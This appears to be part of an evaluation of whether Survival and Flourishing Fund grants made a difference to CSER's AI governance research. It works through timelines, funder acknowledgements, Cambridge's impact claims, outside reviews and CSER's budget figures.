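In July 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huw Price and Yang Liu held a workshop where researchers from China and the West discussed obstacles to cooperation on AI. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and three Chinese co-authors followed this with a paper, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argued that mistrust between East Asia and the West comes more from misunderstanding and less from fundamental disagreement than people often suppose. They also argued that countries can cooperate without agreeing on everything, and can sometimes settle on a practical rule while disagreeing about the values behind it. They recommended translating key documents and exchanging researchers.

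These steps are sensible, but they suit some obstacles better than others. Translation helps when two governments misread each other, but much less when they understand each other well and each wants to be ahead.

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and asked for comments. Belfield and colleagues from CSER and the neighbouring Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence replied in favour of strict rules and denied that these would slow AI down. They wrote mainly about current uses of AI and little about catastrophes. That may have been a good tactic with officials drafting rules for existing products, but it makes the link to existential risk indirect.

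By 2021 the AI work covered more topics. CSER (2022) listed twelve papers for May to September 2021, and four were about AI. They covered benchmarks, regulation, the use of AI in Indian agriculture, and how governments should monitor AI. Whittlestone wrote the last of these with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. The two wanted governments to make their own measurements of AI systems' abilities and effects, so that governments would depend less on what companies chose to disclose.

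### What came before the money

SFF first recommended a grant to CSER in the third quarter of 2019, so its grants cannot have funded any work that CSER had finished by then.

| Work | Date | Could SFF's grants have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | February 2018 | No |
| Advice on the EU's AI ethics guidelines | Before April 2019 | No |
| Chapter on AI and nuclear weapons | 2019, before the first grant | No |
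| Working paper on synthetic media | Mid-2019 | Very unlikely |
| Role-play exercises | Over 30 by September 2019; paper in 2020 | Perhaps with the paper and later sessions |
| Cooperation between China and the West | Workshop in July 2019; paper in 2020 | Perhaps with the paper |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | Workshop in April 2019; report in April 2020 | With the later stages |
| Reply on the EU White Paper | 2020 | Yes |
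| Paper on government monitoring | 2021 | Yes |

The paper on the role-play exercises appeared in 2020, after two rounds of SFF grants, but Avin had done most of the work behind it before SFF's money could have made much difference. CSER had already counted over a dozen sessions in its spring 2019 report, and over thirty by September.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which CSER wrote with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and others, is the clearest case. It surveyed how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI, and recommended more caution about publishing research. Belfield and Avin then drew on it when advising the EU's expert group on its draft ethics guidelines. CSER said this advice helped to influence the guidelines. SFF deserves no credit for any influence the advice had. Tallinn may deserve a little, because his earlier donations, which were separate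 from the grants SFF organised, had helped to set up the centre.

The grants arrived early enough to have helped with the later work, but the dates don't show whether they did. The largest grant came in the first half of 2021, so even the monitoring paper, published that August, was probably well under way before CSER could spend the money.

### Looking for the funders' names

CSER's report for April to September 2019 does not mention SFF, Tallinn or BERI, but it names funders for three new research posts. The Isaac Newton Trust was paying for one on global justice and the governance of global risks, and the Grantham Foundation for one on population and the environment. Templeton World Charity Foundation was the main funder of a 12-month post on responsible innovation. CSER was also using project funding to hire two part-time assistants for research on responsible investment.

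None of these posts was specifically about AI. SFF's absence from the report is also weak evidence. Its first grant may not have reached Cambridge by September, and a centre has more reason to name the funder of a three-year post than a donor who added $40,000 to the general budget. BERI's absence is even weaker evidence, because BERI is relaxed about credit and the people it helps do not always acknowledge it.

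An acknowledgement in one of the later papers would be better evidence, particularly if it named the researcher whose salary SFF's money paid. Without one, the funding test gives no reason to credit SFF with any particular piece of AI work.

The staff list supports the same conclusion. According to the 2021 case study by the University of Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin had worked at CSER since 2015 and Belfield since January 2017, so SFF did not bring any of the three there, though its money may have helped to keep them. Given the timing, the grants could more plausibly have helped to bring in the people who joined CSER's AI team in 2020, including John Burden and Matthijs Maas, but it isn't known who paid for their posts.

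### The university's case for its own influence

The case study contains the strongest claims for CSER's effect on the world. Cambridge chose the supporting evidence and had an incentive to make the claims strong, because a university's public research funding depends partly on its results in the Research Excellence Framework.

The University of Cambridge's boldest claim about CSER's AI work is that OpenAI followed the centre's recommendation in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version, for fear that people would misuse it. The report came out before this decision, and its recommendation does resemble what OpenAI did. But several OpenAI employees had helped write the report, and its lead author, Brundage, had since joined the company, so OpenAI may have been acting on a view that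 its own people already held.

The evidence offered is a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition that later worked with CSER on publication norms. The programme lead would know the debate well, but was a collaborator and did not speak for OpenAI. A statement from OpenAI that the report had changed its plans would be much more convincing.

The case study also claims a "significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper, through two written submissions and discussions with the Commission's expert group. The supporting document for this claim is a copy of the advice, which proves that CSER sent it but not that it changed the White Paper. The reply that Belfield and his colleagues wrote in 2020 could not have influenced the White Paper, which had already been published.

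CSER has better evidence of its influence outside AI. The coordinator of a parliamentary group on future generations wrote that the group would not exist without CSER's research, and the leader of a campaign for a Future Generations Bill gave CSER similar credit. Both were sympathetic to CSER, but they were describing their own decisions. The case study contains no such account from anyone at OpenAI or the Commission.

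Even if all the case study's claims about AI were true, they would be little evidence that SFF's grants made a difference. The AI part of the case study is based on the 2018 report and omits both *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and the role-play exercises.

### What outsiders thought

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, gave a much less favourable view in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (June 2021). He looked through the past work of the people on CSER's website and sorted them by whether they shared his priorities, which centre on the very long-term future. He counted about 5 who did, 4 he was unsure of, and 14 he called "unaligned or unproductive". By this count, he valued the work of between a fifth and two fifths of the researchers.

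The count is better evidence of CSER's breadth than of the quality of its AI research. A good climate scientist could be in the group of 14 just because Sempere considered their topic unimportant, and the label doesn't distinguish that from poor work. He also thought CSER had a small group of strong researchers, whom he didn't name and who could well have included the AI team.

Sempere acknowledged how subjective this was, and relayed a complaint that it was "almost unfairly" so. In the comments, he added that CSER's leaders presumably thought the centre valuable and probably knew more about it than he did. He thought he should probably average their view with his own, but had not done so in the review. When a commenter said this seemed true of his other evaluations too, he agreed, and said he had noticed it more with CSER because his verdict was so negative. No commenter identified themselves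 as replying for CSER.

A pseudonymous reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors each year assessed each of CSER's AI papers and was lukewarm about several from 2020. The reviewer doubted that the role-play games had produced much insight, and thought the paper on China and the West offered more recommendations than analysis. The following year, the reviewer thought highly of a paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Belfield on whether competition law would allow AI companies to cooperate on safety. But the reviewer also shared Sempere's impression that many people at CSER were not really working on the long term.

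CSER looks better when measured by citations. In a database that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled, it ranked third for citations of non-technical work on AI safety from 2016 to 2020. But the field was small, and most of those years came before SFF's first grant.

### What flexible money can and cannot explain

Even full accounts might not show what the grants achieved. Suppose CSER had set aside $100,000 of its own flexible money for an AI researcher, and then received $100,000 from SFF. It could pay the researcher with SFF's money and use its own to hire a biologist. The accounts would show SFF funding AI research, even though CSER would have hired the AI researcher anyway and the grant had allowed it to add the biologist.

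A rough alternative is to credit each donor in proportion to its share of the budget. CSER spent about £854,000 in the 2019–20 academic year. The grants recommended for it in the two 2019 rounds came to $110,000, or roughly £85,000, about a tenth of that spending. AI was one of CSER's four research areas and the subject of a third of its papers in mid-2021. If between a quarter and a third of the full $312,000 went on AI, AI work received $78,000 to $104,000 over three years, perhaps enough to employ one junior researcher for a year or two. This is only an illustration, since CSER may have divided the money quite differently.

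Proportional credit could also be too generous. CSER had planned to spend about £1.1 million in 2019–20 but spent nearly £250,000 less, a shortfall almost three times what the 2019 rounds had recommended for it. The pandemic was the likely reason. By autumn 2020, CSER reported that its staff had moved to fully remote work, which would have cut spending on travel and events. A little extra money may therefore have changed nothing that year, although CSER could have kept it for later.

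There is still a reasonable case for the grants. Much of CSER's AI work was the kind project funders seldom pay for, such as a month spent inside a company, a reply to a government consultation due within a few weeks, or a game that its designer was still revising. Flexible money can cover such work at short notice, and the new posts that CSER's other funders were paying for in 2019 were on different subjects. This would explain why the grants left so little trace. But the argument would be just as plausible if CSER had spent the money on climate research, so it doesn't show that the grants paid for AI work.

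### The later AI programme

CSER's AI work continued after the grants ended, partly under another name. The 2021 case study already lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, the programme for which SFF recommended money in 2024. On the EA Forum, where he posts as Sean_o_h, he still describes himself as its director and says it works on AI strategy, safety and governance. He lists his CSER work separately, as work on global catastrophic risks. Whittlestone left around the end of 2021 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks.
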